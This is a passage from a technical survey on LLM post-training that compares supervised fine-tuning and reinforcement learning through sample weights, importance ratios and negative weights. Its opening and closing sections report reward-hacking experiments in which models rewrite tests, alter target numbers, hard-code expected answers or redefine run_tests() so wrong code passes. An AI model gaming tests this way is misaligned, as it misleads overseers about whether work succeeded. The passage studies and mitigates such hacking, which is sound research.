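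The researchers collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, had passed by cheating. When eight models were trained with reinforcement learning without SFT first, six did not learn to cheat. After SFT on the o4-mini solutions, several of those six began cheating within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually cheated more than 96% of the time, though Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to zero.

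Khalifa and colleagues then deleted the cheating examples and repeated both stages with the Qwen model. Cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of problems honestly, the best result of any condition. Inoculation did worse. Asking for the exploit during reinforcement learning and removing the request at test time kept cheating below 20%, but honest performance dropped early on and recovered only partly. (Penalising cheating during reinforcement learning also preserved honest performance.)

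Setting the weight of about one example in eighty to zero therefore decided how a later stage of training turned out. This strongly supports the weight view, even though it comes from one model and one task. In three small models trained on exactly 2,000 examples, cheating also began earlier when 10% or 20% of the examples were cheats than when 5% were. Clarke and colleagues found the reverse. The results probably differ because the honest and cheating examples here had the same kind of prompt, so the model had no cue to associate with cheating.

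The result is also compatible with the GPT-4o-mini experiment. There too, training on honest answers reduced hacking when the prompt stayed the same. Hacking increased only when the researchers changed the prompt between generation and training. Countdown-Code used one prompt throughout, and deleting a cheating example also deleted its reasoning.

Content still affected what kind of cheating the models learned. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, almost always rewrote the test. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that discovered cheating during reinforcement learning always changed the target number instead. Both tricks earned the same reward, so the reward can't explain the difference, though the different models may partly explain it. The larger model's cheating also spread to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among its solutions that passed the visible tests,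 the share that cheated rose from 3% before training to 38% after both stages. There it mostly cheated by hard-coding the expected answers, a different trick from the one training had rewarded.

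## Whether reweighting old samples can replace fresh ones

In the forgetting experiments, answers drawn from the current policy worked better. If weights can correct for the source, as the weight view implies, developers could keep a stock of old answers and reweight it as the policy changes, instead of generating new ones. The sampling view predicts that this would work less well than using fresh answers.

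### Frequency times weight

Suppose the answers to a prompt come from a source q, which might be an older policy, a larger model or a person. The average update is

Σ q(y|x) w(y) ∇log π(y|x)

The frequency q and the weight w appear only as a product. An answer that makes up 2% of the data and has weight 3 has the same average effect as one that makes up 6% and has weight 1. Now set w = (π/q)A, where A is the weight the answer would get if the current policy had written it. The q cancels:

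Σ q (π/q) A ∇log π = Σ π A ∇log π

The right-hand side is the on-policy update. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) uses the same identity to interpret SFT on correct answers, some from the current policy and some from another source. It proves that this training is REINFORCE with right-or-wrong rewards plus an importance-weighted term for the answers from the other source.

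The toy model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and has one adjustable score for each. A and C are correct and B is wrong. The training answers come from an older version of the model.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Current probability, π | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Frequency in the old data, q | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Ratio, π/q | 2.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Push on the score, fresh answers | +0.15 | −0.21 | +0.06 |
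| Push, old answers without ratios | −0.15 | −0.21 | +0.36 |
| Push, old answers with ratios | +0.15 | −0.21 | +0.06 |

Without the ratios, training lowers the probability of A, even though A is correct and is the model's most common answer. With the ratios, the old data give exactly the same average update as fresh data.

### Missing answers and large ratios

Now suppose the old data contain no A, only B (40%) and C (60%). A contributes nothing to the sum, whatever its weight. The ratio-weighted update lowers A by 0.10 as it raises C. A negative weight on B would return some probability to A, but it would do so even if A were wrong.

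Fresh sampling has a similar limit, since training can't reinforce a correct answer that the policy never generates. Unlike a pool of old samples, though, new batches change as the policy improves.

Rare answers cause a different problem. Suppose answer A makes up 1% of the old data but the current policy produces it half the time, so its weight, the ratio of the two, is 50. In a batch of 100 old answers, there is a 37% chance that A never appears and gets no weight, a 37% chance that it appears once and gets the right amount, and a 26% chance that it gets at least double the right amount. A's total weight is correct on average, but most batches are far off. Statisticians measure the lost precision by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². For a batch in which A appears once, this is about 4, so the 100 old answers are worth roughly four fresh ones.

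Long answers make this much worse, because an answer's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. In *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the upper bound on the corrected gradient's variance grows as (1 + v)ˡ, where l is the number of tokens and v measures how much one token's ratio varies. If v is 0.01, this factor is 2.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens.

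Developers therefore apply only part of the correction. PPO, GRPO and RAFT++ (a version of rejection sampling) clip large ratios. Many methods also weight each token by its own ratio instead of by the product of the ratios for the whole answer. This corrects how often a token follows the preceding text, but not how often that preceding text appears, which still depends on the old source.

### SFT as a policy gradient

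Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, apply the identity to ordinary demonstrations. If each prompt has one demonstration y*, the SFT update equals this average over the policy's own answers:

E[(1/π(y|x)) 1[y = y*] ∇log π(y|x)]

The indicator 1[y = y*] is 1 if the answer matches the demonstration and 0 otherwise. With this indicator as the reward, SFT is reinforcement learning with an extra weight of 1/π. Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's poor generalisation to this weight, because it becomes very large when the policy assigns the demonstration a low probability. Their method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), cancels the weight by multiplying by π. They apply this token by token, so each demonstrated token's weight is the policy's current probability for it.

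The diagnosis is misleading, as Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*. The policy samples the demonstration with probability π, which cancels the 1/π in the average, so SFT's gradient doesn't explode. For a token with probability 0.01, the gradient on the token's own logit has size 0.99, and for any token this size can't exceed 1.

DFT is still a drastic change. Its push on the same token is 0.0099, and it pushes hardest on tokens with probability 0.5 rather than on the least likely tokens, as SFT does. SFT maximises the average log-probability of the demonstrated tokens. Because π ∇log π = ∇π, DFT maximises their average probability instead.

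MaxRL made the opposite change, replacing the pass rate with its logarithm, and also improved results. The two findings are compatible because the pass rate is the probability of producing any correct answer, whereas DFT uses the probability of one particular next token. A demonstration may use an unlikely word where the model's usual word would work just as well, and DFT gives such words little weight.

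Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on 100,000 worked solutions. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 15.9 to 18.0 with SFT and to 31.6 with DFT. In a second experiment, they sampled four answers from the model for each of 100,000 questions and kept the correct ones, about 140,000. For DPO, they paired correct and wrong answers from the same samples.

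| Method | Training answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | fixed | 23.2 |
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | fixed | 24.0 |
| PPO | fresh | 28.7 |
| GRPO | fresh | 32.0 |
| DFT | fixed | 35.4 |

Rejection sampling and DFT used the same correct answers and training settings, so the 11-point difference comes from the weights, which is strong evidence for the weight view. DFT's lead over GRPO is less convincing, because the comparison used one small model, GRPO drew only four answers per question, and its learning rate was a fiftieth of DFT's. GRPO may have needed more training.

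DFT also probably does not work by making old data on-policy. If the demonstrator always gives the same answer, the exact importance ratio is the policy's probability for the whole answer. When Wu and colleagues used that weight, the model scored 15.8, about the same as before training, because whole-answer probabilities are so small that they leave almost no training signal. DFT's token-level weights probably help mainly by reducing the influence of unlikely tokens.

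Giving little weight to unlikely tokens is a disadvantage when those tokens contain what the model needs to learn. People often collect demonstrations because the model can't yet produce them. On the factual questions in Natural Questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. A perfect importance correction would have the same drawback, since it would give almost no weight to facts the policy never states.

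### SFT as a lower bound on reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect the two methods through an inequality. Let J be the policy's average reward. Rewritten as an average over the data source, it is

J = E_q[(π/q) r]

For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. If rewards are never negative, it follows that

J ≥ E_q[r(1 + log(π/q))]

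When rewards are 1 or 0, the only part of the right-hand side that depends on the policy is the average of log π over correct answers. SFT on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the average reward. The bound is exact when π = q and loosens as π moves away from q. It replaces a ratio π/q of 2 with 1.69, 10 with 3.30, and 0.1 with −1.30.

Importance-weighted SFT (iw-SFT) tightens the bound with a third distribution, s, chosen to stay close to the current policy. Writing π/q as (s/q)(π/s) and applying the inequality only to the second factor gives

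J ≥ E_q[r(s/q)(1 + log(π/s))]

Each correct answer now has weight s/q. If s is a frozen copy of the current policy, this weight is the exact importance ratio and the gradient is the on-policy gradient, with the full variance of importance weighting. If s = q, the method is plain SFT. Qin and Springenberg report 66.7% on the AIME 2024 competition and describe the method as competitive with more advanced reinforcement learning algorithms.

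Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, show that DFT also fits this scheme, with an s that favours demonstrations that are already likely under the policy. They prove that DFT's bound is tighter than SFT's whenever the policy gives the demonstrations unequal probabilities. But giving likely demonstrations more weight makes them likelier still, which raises their weight again, and training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. On medical questions, DFT moved a Llama-2-7B model far from its starting point in KL divergence, and with 10,000 training examples it left the model less accurate than before.

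The proposed fix, ASFT, adds a KL penalty with coefficient 0.05. The table shows average accuracy by number of training examples for the Llama model on medical questions and for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics.

| Training | Medical, 10,000 | Medical, 100,000 | Maths, 10,000 | Maths, 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.4 | 31.4 | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| SFT | 33.4 | 35.7 | 16.7 | 19.2 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 31.0 | 31.9 | 16.8 | 19.2 |
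| DFT | 29.2 | 38.1 | 27.8 | 26.0 |
| ASFT | 42.0 | 40.0 | 28.8 | 30.5 |

The penalty did not help plain SFT, so the gain comes from combining it with DFT's weights. However, ASFT does more than reweight old answers, because its penalty, like GRPO's, acts as SFT on the starting model's own next tokens.

A simpler change to the weights can also protect old abilities. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) weight each demonstrated token by π/π_old, where π_old is a recent copy of the policy. The weight becomes zero once the token's probability has risen by more than 28%. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on long mathematical solutions. SFT cut its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, from 78.1% to 33.5%, while their weighted version cut it to 69.8%. The average mathematics scores were similar, at 36.8 and 35.9.

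In the forgetting experiments, this kind of protection appeared to come mainly from fresh samples. Here, most of it came from reweighting a fixed dataset. However, the ratio compares two versions of the policy and doesn't account for where the data came from. The method therefore limits how much each token's probability can change, but it doesn't make the data on-policy.

### Reweighting preference pairs

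In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) were among the first to try replacing fresh samples with reweighted old ones in DPO. They imagined drawing pairs of answers from the current policy and keeping only those already in the preference dataset. Each stored pair would then appear in proportion to π(y⁺|x)π(y⁻|x), so they multiplied its DPO loss by that product.

For long answers the product is tiny and varies widely between pairs, so WPO instead uses each answer's geometric mean token probability, adjusted for how confident the model is at each token. Suppose two 200-token answers have geometric mean token probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. The policy is about 17 billion times as likely to write the first, but before the adjustment its WPO weight is only 1.125 times as large. The weights are stable because they make only a very small part of the correction.

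The table shows win rates against GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length. The hybrid data combine answers from the starting model with answers from GPT-4-turbo.

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| DPO, other models' answers | 20.6 | 28.2 |
| WPO, other models' answers | 24.4 | 33.8 |
| DPO, hybrid data | 37.9 | 44.2 |
| WPO, hybrid data | 42.0 | 45.8 |

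Reweighting with WPO closed 22% of the gap between ordinary and hybrid DPO for Mistral and 35% for Llama. That gap reflects more than freshness, because the hybrid data also included GPT-4-turbo's answers and new labels. When trained with WPO only on its own answers, Llama did better than when trained on other models' answers, but Mistral did slightly worse, so Mistral had no on-policy advantage to recover. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Mistral's own answers were too poor to learn from. They also acknowledge that where there is a gap, WPO doesn't fully close it.

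Most of WPO's gain came from weighting pairs by how likely the policy was to generate the rejected answer. Weighting them only by the likelihood of the preferred answer usually did worse than plain DPO. This makes sense if the policy needs to train on its own bad answers to unlearn them but can learn from good answers whatever their source.

### Tests from 2026

Li and colleagues compared several ways of weighting tokens, using LoRA and 100,000 mathematics solutions. All the weights are zero or positive. DFT weights each token by its probability, TALR uses a similar weight with a minimum, ProFit drops tokens below a probability threshold, and EAFT gives more weight to tokens where the model is uncertain.

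| Weighting | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 15.5 | 21.9 | 20.0 |
| EAFT | 14.4 | 22.7 | 19.8 |
| ProFit | 26.9 | 34.4 | 32.7 |
| TALR | 28.2 | 35.8 | 33.9 |
| DFT | 32.8 | 37.5 | 34.7 |

The three methods that reduce the weight of unlikely tokens all did much better than equal weights, but EAFT didn't. The benefit depends on the task. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on code, DFT averaged 40.0 on three programming benchmarks, compared with 45.7 for equal weights.

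Their own method, SCALE, first runs ordinary SFT and then learns how strongly to apply the resulting changes at each token. This strength can be negative, which reverses the change. Without using fresh answers, SCALE averaged 37.8 over three runs of the smallest model, against 32.3 for DFT. So DFT had not extracted everything useful from the old data, but SCALE does more than reweight examples.

All these scores were measured right after fine-tuning. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such gains remain after further training on fresh answers. They fine-tuned models with a range of token weightings, then gave each the same GRPO training on logic puzzles. The rankings changed considerably. For Qwen3-1.7B, training only on tokens above a probability threshold gave the best score before reinforcement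 learning and the worst after it, below plain SFT.

Their alternative, PEAR, uses real importance ratios. Qwen3-8B wrote the training answers, so its probability for each token is known. PEAR weights a token by the product of the ratios for all the tokens after it, on the reasoning that a token is of little use if the policy would never continue the way the data do. To limit the variance, it clips each token's ratio to between 0.92 and 1.35 and clips the final weight as well. Average mathematics scores after GRPO were:

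| Weights during SFT | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9 | 23 | 39 | 36 |
| Ratio for the token itself | 10 | 18 | 38 | 30 |
| Ratios for the rest of the answer (PEAR) | 12 | 26 | 44 | 41 |

Weighting each token by its own ratio, the usual shortcut, mostly made results worse. PEAR helped at every size, and a version with one ratio for the whole answer also beat SFT on the logic puzzles. This is better evidence for importance correction than DFT provides, because the weights depend on the data's source. But PEAR also worked when a different model, Qwen3-32B, supplied the probabilities in place of the true source, so the gain doesn't depend on an exact correction. Every model in the table then trained on fresh answers, so the experiment supports reweighting as preparation for on-policy training, not as a replacement for it.

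*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He et al., 2026) uses fresh answers from the policy only to set the weights. The method draws two answers to each question, estimates the pass rate p from them, and runs SFT on an expert solution with weight 1 − p. On MATH-500, the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 52.2% with SFT, 57.4% with this method and 59.4% with GRPO, which drew eight answers per question. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 24.2%, 24.2% and 36.2%. Weights based on fresh answers thus recovered most of GRPO's advantage over SFT for the larger model, but none of it for the smaller one.

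### An experiment that would settle the question

These studies either change the data, the learning rate or the stage of training along with the weights, or use only a rough correction. A cleaner test would use short answers, such as Countdown solutions without written reasoning, so that exact ratios for whole answers stay manageable. Researchers would sample a large pool of answers from the starting model and store each answer's probability.

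They would then compare three runs with the same prompts, judge, advantage formula and number of updates. The first would draw fresh answers at every step. The second would use the old pool, with exact ratios recomputed at every step, and the third would use it without ratios. They would tune the learning rate separately for each run. Repeating the comparison with 10, 100 and 1,000 stored answers per prompt would separate a shortage of samples from any other effect of the samples' age. They should measure forgetting and performance on harder puzzles as well as the task score.

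If only frequency times weight matters, the second run should catch up with the first as the pool grows, and the effective sample size should predict how far behind it is. If it stays behind even when the effective sample size is large, fresh sampling has an effect that the weights don't account for.

A fourth run could apply the correction in reverse. The policy would generate fresh answers, weighted by q/π so that on average they match a fixed set of demonstrations from q. If the model then forgot as much as it does under SFT on those demonstrations, the cause would be the distribution that the weights produce. If it forgot much less, that would be the best evidence yet for the sampling view.

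## Whether negative weights do more than dropping bad samples

Filtering and rejection sampling give a bad answer weight zero, while REINFORCE with a baseline, GRPO and DPO give it a negative weight. The negative weight uses information that filtering discards, but sometimes makes no difference on average.

### The same average update, with different noise

When rewards are either right or wrong and answers are sampled from the current policy, the average update depends only on the gap between the weights on correct and wrong answers, by Davis and Recht's theorem. Weights of 1 and 0 give the same average update as weights of 0 and −1, because raising the pass rate p is the same as lowering the failure rate, 1 − p.

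Single updates can still differ greatly. Suppose a model gives correct answers A and B with probability 0.4 each and a wrong answer C with probability 0.2, and each answer has its own adjustable score.

| | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only, policy samples A | +0.6 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Correct answers only, policy samples B | −0.4 | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Correct answers only, average | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.16 |
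| Wrong answers only, policy samples C | +0.4 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| Wrong answers only, average | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.16 |

The averages match, but training on correct answers changes the gap between A and B by 1.0 at every step, in one direction or the other, while training on wrong answers does not change it. Once C has disappeared, training on wrong answers stops, but training on correct answers keeps changing the gap at random. This random walk tends to reach a point where one answer dominates, and it is slow to leave because the policy then rarely samples the other. The model loses variety even though nothing in the objective favours A over B. Subtracting the group's mean reward avoids this, because a group with only correct answers then gets weight zero.

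### Rejection sampling against GRPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared the two approaches by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems ranging from school exercises to olympiad questions. Each iteration used 1,024 prompts with four answers each, and the reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They tuned each method separately. The scores are average accuracy on three benchmarks, with 16 answers to each problem.

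| Method | Weight on wrong answers | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 0 | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 0 | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Iterative DPO | negative | 48.8 | not reported |
| PPO | usually negative | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | −1 | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | negative, or 0 if all four are wrong | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | −1, or 0 if all four are wrong | 56.4 | 28.5 |

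RAFT is rejection sampling with new answers at every iteration. It takes more than one gradient step on each batch, so after the first step the answers come from a slightly older version of the model. RAFT++ corrects for this with PPO's importance ratio, ρ, and clipping, so a token in a correct answer has weight ρ if ρ is below a ceiling and zero otherwise.

This change to the weights on correct answers raised accuracy by 3.8 points for Qwen and 1.7 for Llama. Using the wrong answers as well, as GRPO does, added only another 0.2 and 0.8 points. REINFORCE, which gives every wrong answer a weight of −1, did worse than RAFT++ on both models, so applying negative weights indiscriminately did harm.

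The clipping turned out to be necessary. With the ratio alone, Qwen earned less reward in training than with plain RAFT. Earlier work found that clipping rarely takes effect and can be left out, but Xiong and colleagues suggest that it matters in the rare cases where the ratio is far from 1. Training on only correct answers also creates a feedback loop, because a token that becomes more likely gets a larger ρ and so a larger push.

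The final scores were close, but RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, slowed noticeably after about 100 iterations, and then fell behind. Entropy, which measures how unpredictable the model's next token is, dropped much faster with RAFT++ than with GRPO in both models. A model with low entropy writes nearly the same solution every time, so it seldom finds new ones to learn from. The researchers conclude that wrong answers help mainly by keeping the policy's outputs varied, which fits the toy example.

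They tested this by raising RAFT++'s clipping ceiling from 1.2 to 1.28 for the Llama model. Entropy stayed higher, and the model earned more reward late in training. The ceiling mostly restricts rare tokens. With a ceiling of 1.2, training stops raising the probability of a token that starts at 0.01 once it reaches 0.012, while a token that starts at 0.9 can never reach its limit of 1.08. So changing how training treats correct answers can preserve some variety without negative weights.

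### Which part of GRPO helps

GRPO differs from plain REINFORCE in several ways, so Xiong and colleagues trained the Llama model with six versions of REINFORCE to separate their effects. The table gives the weights on a correct and a wrong answer in a group of four.

| Version | None correct | One correct | Two correct | Three correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | −1 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 | 1 |
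| Subtract the mean | 0 | 1.5 / −0.5 | 1 / −1 | 0.5 / −1.5 | 0 |
| Remove all-correct groups | −1 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 | 0 |
| Remove all-wrong groups | 0 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 | 1 |
| Remove both (Reinforce-Rej) | 0 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 | 1 / −1 | 0 |
| Remove both, divide by standard deviation | 0 | 1.15 / −1.15 | 1 / −1 | 1.15 / −1.15 | 0 |
| GRPO, for comparison | 0 | 1.73 / −0.58 | 1 / −1 | 0.58 / −1.73 | 0 |

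Removing prompts on which every answer was wrong brought the largest gain in training reward. Removing prompts on which every answer was correct did little by itself. Removing both gave slightly more reward and steadier entropy. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards added almost nothing. The researchers concluded that GRPO beats REINFORCE mainly because it ignores prompts on which every answer is wrong.

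On average, the all-wrong groups raise the pass rate, contributing (1 − p)³∇p for each answer. Removing them cuts the weight on a prompt with a pass rate of 1% from 2 to 1.03 and hardly affects easier prompts. Since their average effect is helpful, the harm must come from noise or from taking large steps. Training on an all-wrong group makes four particular answers less likely without indicating a better one, which is close to the researchers' explanation of high variance and misleading gradients.

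One result doesn't fit their conclusion. Subtracting the mean also gives all-wrong groups zero weight, yet that version earned no more reward than plain REINFORCE and moved further from the starting model. In groups of four, its weights are within about 15% of GRPO's, so it should have behaved much like GRPO. Either small implementation details matter a lot, or the curves vary considerably from run to run.

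The small groups also explain why dividing by the standard deviation made so little difference. With four answers per group, the division can change the relative weight of two mixed groups by at most 15%. MaxRL, which made large gains with a different divisor, used groups of 16 to 128 answers.

### Training only on the wrong answers

The strongest case for negative weights comes from Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. They split reinforcement learning into training only on correct answers and training only on wrong answers, then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 competition problems with each half and with standard methods. The method in the last row trains on both kinds of answer but multiplies the weight on correct ones by 0.1.

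| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Weights 0.1 and −1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

A model that never trained on a correct answer came within a point of the best pass@1 score on MATH. It also solved as many problems in 256 attempts as the starting model, while the model trained only on correct answers lost almost six points. The AIME results are less certain because the competition has 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

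Entropy followed the same pattern. It stayed near its starting level when the model trained on wrong answers and dropped quickly when it trained on correct ones, with PPO and GRPO in between.

The two halves have identical objectives apart from a constant, because one raises p and the other lowers 1 − p, although Zhu and colleagues describe them as two learning paradigms with separate objectives. The same is true of the version with weights 0.1 and −1. The different results must therefore come from the training procedure. The researchers took several steps on each batch, clipped the ratios and averaged over the tokens of each answer, all of which break the exact equivalence. The random drift in the toy example would also produce this pattern. If this explanation is right, the two halves should become more alike with smaller steps, larger batches and one step per batch.

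MaxRL's gains in pass@k came from extra weight on hard prompts, but here every prompt has the same average weight in both halves.

### Where the freed probability goes

Unlike a positive weight, a negative weight on an answer specifies only which answer should lose probability, not which should gain it. Zhu and colleagues showed that when training pushes one token down, the score of every other token rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternatives gain the most.

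Suppose a model about to write a number gives "5" a probability of 0.6, "6" a probability of 0.3, and "4", the right answer, 0.1. The table shows the probabilities after one step of size 1.

| | "5" (wrong) | "6" (wrong) | "4" (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Weight −1 on "5" | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Weight +1 on "4" | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Most of the probability that "5" loses goes to the other wrong number. The negative weight on "5" produces the same update whether "4" or "6" is correct, so where the lost probability goes depends only on the probabilities the model already gives the other answers.

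Fresh samples correct this mistake. The policy now writes "6" more often, the judge marks it wrong, and the next updates lower its probability too. Training finds the right answer by elimination, which works well if the model already gives that answer a reasonable probability and few wrong answers are plausible. With a fixed dataset, the answers that gain probability are not sampled and judged, so DPO can suffer from likelihood displacement. How useful a negative weight is therefore depends on where the answers come from, as the sampling view would predict.

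A second model, Qwen3-4B, supports this reading. It has a "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length, and an ordinary mode. In thinking mode it already solved 94.5% of the MATH problems at the first attempt. Zhu and colleagues trained it in ordinary mode, where it reached 94.0% when trained on wrong answers alone and 93.9% with GRPO. Training on correct answers alone brought no improvement and made pass@k significantly worse on two of the three benchmarks. The model already had the ability, so suppressing wrong answers was enough to reach this accuracy in ordinary mode.

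Zhu and colleagues think that training on wrong answers also protects general knowledge. If the model is nearly certain of a token, perhaps because grammar requires it, training lowers that token's probability only slightly, even when it appears in a wrong answer. Performance still declined noticeably after several hundred steps of training on wrong answers alone, but it didn't when correct answers kept a tenth of their usual weight. The experiments also used only Qwen models, which are unusually strong at mathematics for their size, so training on wrong answers may work less well for other models.

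### Smaller models and preference training

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?*, tested the opposite change. They took GRPO and set every negative weight to zero. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on 1,800 grade-school problems, with eight answers to each. A correct answer earned 1 point, and the right format earned 0.1. The table shows average accuracy on five English-language mathematics benchmarks. RGRA is GRPO without importance ratios and clipping, and REINFORCE uses the raw rewards. (The paper prints 13.4 for the untrained Llama model, but its five scores average 17.2.)

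| Method | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.8 | 32.8 | 17.2 |
| GRPO | 25.6 | 37.3 | 20.1 |
| GRPO, no negative weights | 17.0 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| RGRA | 26.5 | 38.3 | 20.2 |
| RAFT | 8.7 | 36.0 | 19.0 |
| REINFORCE | 22.6 | 30.9 | 19.0 |

Without negative weights, the smallest model collapsed within 20 steps into very short, useless answers. The two larger models lost only 1.6 and 0.3 points. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did slightly better without negative weights on two science benchmarks, at 46.7 against 45.7. Carrino and colleagues call negative feedback indispensable, but their numbers support that only for the smallest model. They also report that on Countdown puzzles, models trained with GRPO or RGRA wrote out their reasoning and reconsidered intermediate answers, while those trained without negative weights gave only a final answer.

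RAFT's collapse on the smallest model is weaker evidence that negative weights help than it looks, because this version of RAFT keeps the best answer to every prompt, even if all eight are wrong, and so gives some wrong answers weight 1. REINFORCE has no negative weights either, since its rewards range from 0 to 1.1. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it did almost five points worse than the version of GRPO without negative weights. One difference between the two is that REINFORCE keeps training on prompts where every answer is correct, and the toy example predicts random drift on those prompts.

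RGRA's success without clipping may be consistent with the finding that RAFT++ needs it. RGRA drops both the ratio and clipping, while the version of RAFT++ that failed dropped only clipping. If training takes only one step per batch, neither the ratio nor clipping has any effect. RGRA also has negative weights and a baseline, so it may have less need for a cap on the weights of correct answers.

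In preference training, the gap between using negative weights and dropping bad samples depends heavily on the data. In *RS-DPO*, Khaki, Li and colleagues (2024) drew 16 answers to each prompt from a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and scored them with a reward model. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks conversations from 1 to 10, the model started at 5.12. With prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, SFT on the best answer lowered its score to 4.84, while DPO on the best and worst answers raised it to 5.34. PPO reached 5.22. With prompts from WebGPT, a question-answering dataset, SFT scored 5.15 and DPO 5.24. Unlike SFT, DPO also keeps the policy close to the reference model, which may explain some of the difference.

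### Dropping and penalising reward hacks

The judge in these experiments marks answers correctly. Reward hacking is harder to deal with because the judge rewards the bad answers. If developers can detect the hacks, they can either drop them from the update or penalise them.

In 2025, researchers compared negative weights with dropping bad samples. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution. If the model defined its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one, so a wrong program could pass. The researchers counted an answer as a hack if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones.

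Before training, the model tried this in only 0.09% of its answers. It learned to use the loophole after 80 to 100 steps. By the end, at step 200, it hacked about 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests.

The researchers then used the real tests to label every hack correctly during training and ran each method with three random seeds. The trained models hacked 0.9% of the time when the researchers dropped the hacks and about zero when they penalised them. To the researchers' surprise, both methods also produced models that were better at programming than those trained without the loophole.

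They expected perfect dropping to eliminate hacking, but it left related behaviour in the data. A correct solution that also replaces the tests is not a hack by their definition, so it stayed in the data and earned the full reward. Attempts to replace the tests persisted and became more common during training, and some full hacks also appeared. The penalty runs had few or no such increases.

GRPO's weights show how this can happen. Suppose the policy writes eight answers to a problem: one honest solution, one correct solution that replaces the tests, two honest failures and four hacks. Suppose also that the penalty cancels the reward for passing, so a hack scores the same as a failure.

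| | Honest solution | Correct, replaces tests | Each honest failure | Each hack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacks rewarded | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.58 |
| Hacks dropped | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Hacks penalised | 1.73 | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Dropping the hacks and penalising them both reinforce the correct solution that replaces the tests. Dropping them leaves nothing in the group to discourage replacing the tests. Penalising them gives the four hacks a total weight of −2.31, which outweighs the +1.73 on the correct solution. This negative weight is small while hacks are rare and grows as they become more common.

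The difference between 0.9% and zero is small and comes from only three seeds. But *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) also reports a follow-up with ten seeds and twice as many steps, in which hacking emerged in four runs even though training dropped every true hack.

Deleting the cheating answers was enough in Countdown-Code, where the model learned the trick from another model's answers. Here, the policy found the trick itself and kept producing new attempts, including some in correct solutions. As in the experiment where training on honest code increased hacking, the labels were perfect for the outcome they measured but didn't cover other behavior in the same answers. Dropping every answer that defines its own run_tests() would prevent training from reinforcing these attempts, but it would also discard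 some correct solutions.

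## Whether weights predict which behaviours grow

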